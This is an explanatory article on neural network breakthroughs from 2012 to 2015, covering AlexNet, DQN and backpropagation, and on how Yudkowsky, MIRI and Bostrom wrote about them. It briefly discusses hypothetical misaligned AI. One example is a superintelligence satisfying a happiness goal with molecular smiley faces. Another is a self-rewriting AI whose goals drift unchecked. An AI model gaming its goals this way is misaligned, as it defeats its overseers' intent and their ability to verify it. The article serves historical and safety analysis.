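# Neural networks in AI risk writing, 2012 to 2015

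## Neural networks, the results of 2012 to 2015 and the writers on AI risk

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, which determine what the program does. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s, but for much of that time other methods did better on most practical problems. In October 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within three years, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was the main approach in much of AI research.

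In the same years, a small group of writers published works that shaped the later debate about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. Most had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the web forum LessWrong or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, and neural networks were only one of several possible ways to build it. People have since disputed whether these writers misjudged neural networks. The answer depends partly on what neural networks could do when each text appeared and what had already been published about them.

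### How a neural network learns

Every connection in a network has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function. Learning consists of changing the weights.

Training can be illustrated with a single output unit that has three inputs and omits the curve. The inputs are the brightnesses of three pixels, 1, 0 and 0.5, and the weights start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The output is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the right answer for this picture is 1, the output is 0.6 too low. A standard rule changes each weight by the error times the input on that connection times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 and the third by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The second doesn't change because its input is 0.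 The weights are now 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55, and the same picture gives 0.775. Training repeats this over many pictures, usually with much smaller steps so that the correction for one picture does not undo the others.

A unit like this can only add up evidence from separate inputs, and some tasks need more. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave the example of detecting whether a row of on-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so the network needs hidden units between input and output. The simple rule cannot train these units, because the examples include the right output but not what each hidden unit should have produced.

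Backpropagation solves this problem with the chain rule of calculus. Suppose the third input above comes from a hidden unit instead of a pixel. The final output was 0.6 too low, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is 0.4, so the hidden unit's share of the error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The program then uses 0.24 to adjust the hidden unit's weights, just as it used 0.6 for the output unit's. If the hidden unit receives a pixel of brightness 0.8 (and its curve has a slope of 1 at that point), the weight on that connection rises by 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.096. When a hidden unit feeds several units above it, the program adds up its shares of their errors. It then repeats the process for each layer below until it reaches the inputs.

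Let E be the error, y_i the output of unit i, x_j the total input to a unit j in a higher layer, and w_ji the weight between them. The two steps are ∂E/∂w_ji = ∂E/∂x_j · y_i, which gives the correction for a weight, and ∂E/∂y_i = Σ_j ∂E/∂x_j · w_ji, which passes the error back to the layer below. One backward pass gives the correction for every weight, however many layers the network has.

Rumelhart and colleagues also showed what hidden units can learn to represent. They trained a small network on 100 of the 104 facts about who is related to whom in two family trees, one English and one Italian, and it then got the other four right. One hidden unit separated the English from the Italians, another the generations, and another the branches of the family. The input didn't mark any of these distinctions, since each person just had a separate unit. The three researchers could find them by looking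 at the weights because the network had fewer than a hundred units. This is far harder with millions of weights, which is why critics call neural networks opaque.

### AlexNet

Networks with many layers should have given the best results, but in the 1980s they proved very hard to train. Most specialists in computer vision came to believe that people had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, changed those specialists' minds with a network later nicknamed AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). In a prologue to the paper's 2017 reprint, they recalled that a leading vision conference had once rejected a submission by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into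 how to design a vision system. They wrote that deep networks had failed earlier because they needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation.

The ImageNet contest gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs, labelled by hand and sorted into 1,000 categories. Their programs then had to label photographs they had never seen. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong (ImageNet, 2012). The contest allowed several guesses because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explained in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

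In the official results of ImageNet (2012), the Toronto team came first with an error of 15.3%, and a team based mainly at the University of Tokyo came second with 26.2%. The Tokyo program computed features designed by people, such as summaries of the edges and textures in each part of the picture, and trained only a fairly simple classifier on them. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, lists the winning error of 2011 as 25.8%. If the two years' tests are comparable, results from hand-designed features did not improve between 2011 and 2012.

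Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the 15.3% error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. Averaging five networks without that extra training gave 16.4%, the figure that the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) prints for AlexNet. A single network had an error of 18.2%, still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up, which was itself an average of several classifiers.

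The basic network had eight layers, with 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable parameters, nearly all of them weights. The first five layers were convolutional: each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the same small set of weights is used for every patch, so the network can detect a pattern anywhere in the picture. In the last three layers, every unit was connected to every unit in the layer below. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, consumer hardware made for video games.

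Much of this was old, including backpropagation and convolutional networks, which both dated from the 1980s. The newer ingredients included a simpler response curve, with which a small test network learned six times faster, and dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples. The three wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if one simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets, which is the most useful remark in the paper for anyone trying to forecast AI. They added that they still had many orders of magnitude to go to match the corresponding pathway in the human visual system.

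Neural networks were also improving speech recognition. In the lecture course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky showed figures from November 2012 for a standard set of telephone conversations. A deep network at Microsoft got 18.5% of the words wrong after training on 309 hours of speech. The older statistical method got 27.4% wrong with the same data, and needed 2,000 hours of speech to match the deep network.

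Progress on ImageNet also continued. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, and in February 2015 a Microsoft team reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, against a reported human error rate of 5.1%. The human figure is a rough estimate, since it rests on an annotator who had practised on the categories and on a sample of 1,500 images. People also lose points on this test when they can't tell some of its 120 dog breeds apart or forget that a category exists. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Later that year, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also cited gains in drug discovery and genomics in *Deep Learning*.

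### DQN

The deep Q-network (DQN) from the London company DeepMind chose actions instead of labeling pictures as AlexNet did, which brought it closer to what the writers on AI risk had in mind. It combined a convolutional network with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) applied it to video games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980.

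The network takes in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each possible joystick action. That number, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s, estimates the points still to come if the program takes the action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting for a little less. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but it occasionally takes one at random to learn how many points the other actions lead to.

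The program isn't given the correct values, so it calculates a target from what happens next: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation and γ the discount on later points. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 5.2. The program moves left and scores 1 point, and the network's estimate for the best action on the next screen is 5. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The original estimate was 0.75 below the target, and backpropagation adjusts the weights as it would for an error in classifying a photograph.

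Earlier researchers had found that this kind of training could become unstable, partly because successive screens are so similar and partly because every change to the weights also changes the training targets. DeepMind's main remedy was to store the most recent million frames of play and train on random samples from them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, which describes the later version, calls this replay critical and reports that performance deteriorated severely without it.

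In the December 2013 preprint, Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture and learning algorithm for seven games. They reported the following average scores, along with the median score of an expert human player after about two hours on each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
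| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The DeepMind team described its performance on Beam Rider as close to human, which is generous. It was far behind on the remaining three games, and the team explained that these require strategies that extend over long periods.

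In 2013 a sceptic could cite the precedent of TD-Gammon, a neural network with a single hidden layer that had learned backgammon by playing against itself some twenty years earlier and had reached a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. The results on seven Atari games, all obtained with the same learning algorithm, were evidence against that conclusion, though seven games is a small sample.

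Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the sequel, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* on 26 February 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind. They widened the test to 49 games and reported that DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, DQN scored above 75% on 29 games. In Breakout it found the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball round the back.

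The term "human-level" in the title needs qualifying. The team trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so no single network could play all 49. For each game, the network had about 38 days' worth of play, while the tester had about two hours of practice. Montezuma's Revenge, which demands long-range planning, came last of the 49. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), success across 57 Atari games came only in 2020. Still, Mnih and colleagues presented the work as a step towards one algorithm that could acquire a wide range of skills, which they called a central goal of general artificial intelligence.

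### The writers, and the routes they considered

MIRI is a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in early 2013. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably pursue goals that are bad for them unless somebody first solved the problem of giving it the right ones, which Bostrom calls value loading. In 2009 Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a group blog and forum on reasoning where much of the informal discussion of AI risk took place. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, brought the subject to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence*.

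Several MIRI papers from the period discuss how AGI might arrive or how to prepare for it. They include *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Yudkowsky. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveys proposals for dealing with the danger. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, sets out the institute's research agenda.

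The routes to AGI then under discussion fall roughly into four:

- Hand-designed AI, in which people work out the principles of intelligence and write them into a program. The oldest version is "Good Old-Fashioned AI" (GOFAI), which manipulates symbols under hand-written rules. A more ambitious one is the seed AI, a program able to improve its own design and so to start a run of self-improvement.
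- Brain-inspired or neuromorphic AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying any particular brain.
- Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and running the copy on a computer. In principle this takes a great deal of scanning and computing power but little understanding of how thought works.
- Evolutionary search, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that do best, varies them and repeats.

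The choice of route mattered to these writers because it affects how soon AGI might come and how well its builders would understand it and control its goals.

Neural networks do not fit neatly into this scheme. They look brain-inspired, and the DeepMind team cited research on the visual cortex as the model for its convolutional layers. But Rumelhart and colleagues had warned in 1986 that backpropagation, as it stood, was not a plausible model of how brains learn, and an engineer could equally classify AlexNet as statistics. Neural networks also overlap with evolutionary search, since one of DQN's rivals on the Atari games was a program that evolved a network for each game. A text of the period may therefore include neural networks in brain-inspired AI or machine learning without discussing them separately.

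A chapter published in 2012 could hardly have taken account of a contest result from that October. Bostrom's book, published in July 2014, could have cited AlexNet and the DQN preprint, but not the *Nature* paper, which the journal received only that month. The same is true of MIRI's agenda of December 2014. Forum posts could discuss new results without a publication delay.

| Date | Technical result | Writing on AI risk |
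|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | | Yudkowsky's essays that touch on neural networks |
| 2012 | | Muehlhauser and Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* |
| 13 October 2012 | ImageNet releases the full contest results | |
| December 2012 | Krizhevsky and colleagues present the AlexNet paper | |
| April 2013 | | Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* |
| July 2013 | | Sotala and Yampolskiy, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (journal version December 2014) |
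| December 2013 | DQN preprint by Mnih and colleagues, seven games | |
| July 2014 | | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* |
| September 2014 | Russakovsky and colleagues review five years of the ImageNet contest; best error 6.7% | |
| December 2014 | | Soares and Fallenstein, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* |
| February 2015 | ImageNet error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*; DQN paper in *Nature* by Mnih and colleagues, 49 games | |

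## Yudkowsky's essays on neural networks before 2012

Most of what Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks dates from 2007 and 2008, four or five years before AlexNet. He published it mainly as short posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and moved the posts to LessWrong in 2009. On 29 October 2012, sixteen days after ImageNet released its contest results, the LessWrong user MinibearRex (2012) reposted *Logical or Connectionist AI?* in a series that re-ran the old posts for discussion, but nobody commented.

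Yudkowsky made four claims in these essays, and some have held up better than others. He wrote that neural networks were an old idea sold as new, that resemblance to the brain is no reason to expect success, that networks that work do so because they approximate Bayesian inference, and that builders who don't understand their system cannot make it safe.

### An old idea sold as a new one

Yudkowsky had been arguing about neural networks since at least 1998. That September, a member of a mailing list wrote that artificial networks were so effective, despite their simplicity, that one could easily predict that memory, imagination and semantics would emerge. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* by contrasting classical AI, which takes symbols as the basic units of thought, with connectionism, which holds that nobody can program intelligence explicitly.

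By 2007 Yudkowsky objected to the division between logical AI and neural networks. *The Outside-the-Box Box* is mostly about originality, and it uses neural networks as its example of what people propose when they want to sound original. He wrote that outsiders had offered them as the revolutionary alternative to logical AI for three decades, and that there was "still no general intelligence".

*Logical or Connectionist AI?*, from November 2008, recounts the history of neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 had a layer of inputs and one output unit, which switched on when the weighted sum of the inputs passed a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it could not learn "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the threshold is t and the weights are a and b, then t must be at least 0, because the output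 must be off when both inputs are off. Each input alone must switch the output on, so a and b must both be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the output is wrongly on when both inputs are on.

Hidden units remove the limit, but by Yudkowsky's count it took seventeen years, until 1974, for anyone to discover backpropagation, a way to train them. He thought the method so simple in retrospect that he would have guessed it took a few hours to find. He concluded that if easy mathematics can take that long, it is foolish to put off the theory of safe AI on the grounds that AI is thirty years away.

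Yudkowsky complained that promoters of neural networks had left out the calculus and marketed them as a revolt against logic, arguing that logical AI had failed, so its opposite would work. He named this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, after an imaginary alchemist who puts lemon glazing on lead because the glazing is yellow like gold. The failure of one method supports another only if there are just two, and he gave examples that fit neither camp. One was a running robot whose builders knew exactly how it worked. About twenty simulated neurons controlled it, each with its own equation.

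He was right about the dates, and even AlexNet consisted largely of parts from the 1980s. The two essays differ on whether age counts against a method. In the 2007 post, he uses thirty years without general intelligence as a taunt, whereas in the 2008 post he says that this fact supports no particular conclusion. He doesn't ask in either post whether the old method had ever had enough data and computing power. The AlexNet team later attributed the method's earlier failures to a lack of both.

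### Resemblance to the brain

Some enthusiasts argued that because the brain is a massively parallel network and is intelligent, an artificial network with the same properties should become intelligent too. Yudkowsky replied in *Failure by Analogy* (2008) that a network trained by backpropagation resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. The network and the brain share only "the spiderwebby look", which an earthworm's brain also has. Brains may work well because natural selection improved their design over a very long time, and neurons may just be the material that was available. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but their calculation that their aircraft would fly did not depend on its resemblance to a bird.

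Yudkowsky made the same objection to people who estimate how many operations the brain performs per second and expect any computer that matches it to be intelligent. In his example, someone who gives the figure as 10^17 can't explain why it matters without referring to the brain. *Failure by Affective Analogy*, posted the same day, criticises looser claims, such as praise of neural networks for being decentralised "just like democracies".

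This is logically sound, since two things that share one property need not share another. An early commenter replied that it amounted to advice to prefer better analogies, and that inferences from deep similarities are often good. The dispute then depends on whether artificial networks share the features of the brain that matter, which nobody knew in 2008. Later evidence is mixed, since AlexNet and DQN combined brain-inspired convolutional layers with backpropagation, which was not a plausible model of the brain.

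The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than its tone suggests. It undercuts one reason to expect neural networks to succeed, without giving any reason to expect them to fail. It was aimed at the belief that raw speed would be enough, but a reader could easily have concluded that computing power hardly mattered.

### The argument from Bayesian structure

Bayesian inference means raising or lowering the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicts the evidence compared with its rivals. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that anything that arrives at true beliefs must do this, at least roughly. Suppose a mind starts out knowing nothing about some part of the world and then gains 10 bits of information about it, enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. To gain that information, the mind must have encountered evidence and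 shifted its beliefs in the direction that probability theory prescribes.

Yudkowsky's *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008) relates a neural network to naive Bayes, a method that treats features as independent of one another once the category is known. The example comes from *Neural Categories*, posted the month before, in which a factory sorts "bleggs", which are typically blue and egg-shaped, from "rubes", which are typically red and cubic. The network has a central unit for the category, connected to one unit for each feature. If the central unit has an S-shaped logistic response, 1/(1 + e^−x), and the weights are the right logarithms, its output exactly equals the naive Bayes answer.

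Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 90% of bleggs and 10% of rubes are blue, 80% of bleggs and 20% of rubes are egg-shaped, and the factory handles equal numbers of each. Under Bayes's rule, blueness multiplies the odds of a blegg by 9 and egg shape multiplies them by 4, so the odds for a blue egg are 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. The network gets the same result by adding the logarithms of these factors. Its weights are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln 4 = 1.39, their sum is 3.58 (before rounding), and the logistic function turns that into 0.973. Red and cubic count as −1, so a blue cube gives 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, or a probability of 0.69.

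This result is valid for a very small network, but it fails when features interact. *Neural Categories* describes a case where sea-blue colour and a spheroid shape each suggest that an object contains vanadium, but an object with both always contains palladium. The network can't easily represent this without extra units. Yudkowsky offered no such proof for AlexNet's seven layers of hidden units.

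Yudkowsky still claimed that any neural network that works "will turn out to have Bayesian structure", and that Bayesians would then explain what the network assumes, where it fails and even what its weights mean. The first claim covers any learner once it has succeeded, so nobody in 2008 could have used it to predict whether larger networks would work. He came close to admitting this when he wrote that knowing *that* a process is Bayesian, without knowing how, provides at best a hint.

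The part about explanation is a proper prediction, and Bayesians were slow to fulfil it. In *Everything that Works Works Because it's Bayesian* (2017), the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár recalled that he and his fellow Bayesians had long dismissed deep networks as unprincipled black boxes. They had insisted that models with so many parameters would overfit, fitting their training examples but failing on new ones. Their commitment to Bayesian theory evidently did not help them foresee the success of deep learning.

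### Systems their builders do not understand

In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that neural networks are unsafe. He had a draft ready in August 2006, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

The argument starts from a seed AI that repeatedly rewrites itself. A "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky's term for a safe one, would have to keep exactly the same goal through every rewrite. Even if each rewrite had a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. Neural networks are opaque, so their users cannot check whether the goal has survived. Evolutionary programming has a related defect, because it produces code that passes the tests but may also do something else. Yudkowsky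 denied that anyone could add safety at the end. He dreaded a field full of mature, powerful, public techniques that combine into an unfriendly AI, where building a friendly one would mean redoing three decades of work.

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a December 2008 post, recounts a conversation in which a man tells Yudkowsky that neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work, and that someone who built an AI without knowing how it worked would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome. MIRI later reprinted the post in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala.

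Oddly, *Logical or Connectionist AI?* calls neural networks *more* analysable than the old symbolic programs, where the person typing in the symbols did much of the real thinking. This is compatible with the view that neural networks are hard to analyse if one separates the learning rule, which anyone who knows calculus can follow, from the weights it produces.

The safety argument is strongest if the AI rewrites itself. If people retrain and test each new version, they get repeated chances to catch a wrong goal, and preserving its goals exactly matters less. Yudkowsky never specified how much understanding would be enough, but he thought a lot of it was attainable, and still does. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of his later book with Nate Soares, argues that intelligence can be understood in principle but concedes that such understanding is far off. A weaker version of the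 argument doesn't require self-rewriting. Tests show how a system behaves under the test conditions, and trusting it elsewhere requires knowing something about what it learned.

### The tank story

Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified all of the remaining 100 correctly. When the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

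The researchers in the story rightly held back half their photographs for testing, but those had the same flaw as the rest. Yudkowsky uses the story in the chapter to warn against teaching an advanced AI its goals by example, as the LessWrong post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* explains. Bill Hibbard had proposed an AI that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and then pursue it. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might make tiny molecular smiley faces instead. The examples would fit both real happiness and the appearance of happiness, just as the photographs fitted both tanks and clouds.

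The tank story is probably false. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that he had never found an original source. Gwern Branwen, who collected dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, could not find one either. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the network detected clouds, shadows or differences in film development. The earliest full version in print that Branwen found is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called the story a "legend". In their version, the tanks were photographed on sunny days. Jeff Kaufman, who looked for the source in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word "legend" when he retold the story in a book also published in 1992.

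The tank story may be based on a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their processing also removed differences in overall brightness, which would have made it difficult for the classifier to learn brightness instead of tanks, the mistake described in the story. In February 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He said that about half a century earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles on detecting tanks with a "random net", he had suggested that the net had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin did not report that anyone had checked. Branwen guesses that retellings turned his suggestion into a finding.

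The general problem is real, though usually milder. Branwen cites a 2011 test by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a program trained to recognise cars in ImageNet pictures scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. The drop was large, but the program had clearly learned something about cars. It was not a neural network, and a biased set of photographs can mislead any method that learns from data. Opacity makes the mistake harder to find.

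### What the essays predict about AGI

Several passages read as though Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail. *Artificial Addition* (2007) is a parable about people who want to build calculators but don't understand arithmetic. One of its misguided experts proposes training neural networks to do sums without anyone knowing how they do it. In a comment on *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons". He thought that understanding intelligence was the better route to AGI and that it would be hard to build a mind without that understanding.

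Yudkowsky did not predict in these essays that neural networks would be unable to reach AGI. In the nightmare scenario of the 2008 chapter, he even assumed that opaque techniques might contribute to AGI. He also granted that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of practical problems. He was far more definite about GOFAI, which he believed would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. The essays contain no estimate of how much better networks would become with more layers, more examples and faster hardware, which was the question AlexNet raised four years later.

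## MIRI papers of 2012 to 2014 on how AGI might arrive

Between 2012 and 2014, MIRI's staff and associates published several papers and posts on when AGI might arrive, how fast it might improve itself and how people might keep it safe. They wrote little about neural networks, mainly using them as an example of opaque systems. They hardly mentioned them in forecasts, even in a post published seven months after the ImageNet contest.

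### Forecasts of when AGI would arrive

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* before AlexNet. A preprint was online by 31 March 2012, according to Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and listed developments that could speed it up. One was progress in psychology and neuroscience, and they cited neural networks and reinforcement learning as methods from these fields that had already helped AI. Another was the growth of datasets, which they credited for the biggest advances in speech recognition and translation.

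Both remarks look good in hindsight, since AlexNet depended on a very large set of labelled photographs and DQN combined a neural network with reinforcement learning. But the chapter mentions neural networks only in passing, as something AI had borrowed from the study of the brain, and Muehlhauser and Salamon didn't estimate how capable they might become.

Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, returned to the subject in *When Will AI Be Created?*, which MIRI (2013) posted on 15 May. He began with a 2009 conversation in which Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable.

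Surveys of experts did little to narrow this range. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, the median estimates gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Muehlhauser gave such figures little weight because these conferences tend to attract enthusiasts. He had more respect for a 1973 survey with a more representative sample, in which the most common answer was "more than 50 years". That answer was correct, but it is consistent with both Aaronson's estimate and Yudkowsky's.

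He also considered extrapolating trends. Computing power per dollar had grown steadily for decades, but AI also needs software, and he knew of no software trend outside computer chess that had been as steady for as long. He had written earlier that "for AI you probably need fundamental mathematical insights", which are very hard to predict. He compared them to the 23 problems David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. Some were solved quickly, others took decades, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open in 2013.

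Muehlhauser then listed eight events that could disrupt any forecast. Progress might slow if computing power stopped getting cheaper, researchers had already made the easy discoveries, society collapsed or people became reluctant to build machines more powerful than themselves. It might speed up through a breakthrough in cognitive neuroscience, enhanced human researchers, quantum computing (about which he had doubts) or a "Sputnik moment" that set off a race between governments. Yudkowsky was sceptical that a Sputnik moment would occur. In a passage quoted in *Will AGI surprise the world?*, he predicted that the public would see no difference between the latest AI breakthrough and earlier ones such as Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov.

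The list has no entry for machine learning, and the post never mentions neural networks, deep learning or ImageNet. The closest entry is the one on neuroscience, where Muehlhauser imagined that new tools would let scientists work out how the brain achieves intelligence, and that AI researchers would then copy the method. AlexNet's designers had borrowed some ideas from the visual system but had not needed to know how the brain works.

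He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. He thought this constrained the possible dates "quite a lot", but the rule allows anything from a 69% chance of AI before 2043 to a 69% chance of AI after 2113. It mainly excludes Aaronson's position, because it requires a chance of more than 30% within the century. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) started from a similar range, reporting that many researchers expected AGI within 20 to 100 years. It surveyed proposals for dealing with the danger, so the date mattered mostly as a reason to start that work. The journal received the manuscript in April 2014, 18 months after the AlexNet result and four months after the DQN preprint.

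The ImageNet result was most relevant to one concern in these forecasts, that the easy discoveries had already been made. Muehlhauser wrote that in many parts of AI, new progress clearly took far more effort than earlier progress, and gave language processing as his example. Hand-designed features had stopped improving on ImageNet, so computer vision would have looked like another example until October 2012, when a different method cut the error by more than a third.

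The ImageNet result was much weaker evidence about AGI itself. Labelling photographs does not require planning or reasoning, and some earlier AI milestones had been misleading. Muehlhauser recalled that the statistician I. J. Good had written in 1976 that a grandmaster-level chess program would bring people "within an ace" of a machine more intelligent than any human. A careful forecaster in May 2013 could have suspected that the ImageNet result was also misleading.

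The reasons for AlexNet's success were more informative than its score. Krizhevsky and colleagues had combined mostly old methods with more data and faster hardware, and they expected even larger datasets and faster hardware to bring further gains. If they were right, progress depended less on unpredictable insights and more on computing power, the one input that Muehlhauser thought people could predict. He also wanted a measure of progress that was regular enough to extrapolate and on which some score would imply AGI. ImageNet error later fell fairly regularly, but no score on it would have implied AGI.

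In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2015) gave his reasons for leaving methods out of forecasts. He was mostly interested in "what machines can do, not how they do it", and he thought capabilities were probably easier to forecast than technical solutions. Leaving out methods is sensible when forecasting a date far in the future. It is less convincing when the subject is risk, because MIRI's own writers held that the method determines how well people can understand and control the result.

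### Yudkowsky's model of an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) examined how fast this might happen. He called the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

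He explained it with the nuclear chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In that reaction, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible.

If an AI makes one unit of improvement and k is 0.5, the next round yields 0.5 units, the one after that yields 0.25, and the total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With k at 0.9, the limit is 10. With k at 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round after the first alone yields 1.1^50, or about 117 units.

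The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the reaction took two minutes to double because it relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's rounds are short if it improves itself by changing its software and long if it must wait for a new chip factory.

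Yudkowsky described three scenarios. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. For example, if work w produces an improvement of log(w), reinvesting that improvement achieves very little. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first improvement is 6.908. Reinvesting it gives log(1,006.908) = 6.915, and later rounds barely change the result. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double every one to twelve months.

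The third scenario is the intelligence explosion, in which k is far above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky thought it the most likely, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign that improvements in intelligence were becoming exponentially harder. Humans also achieved everything since then without being able to enlarge or redesign their brains, while an AI might be able to do so.

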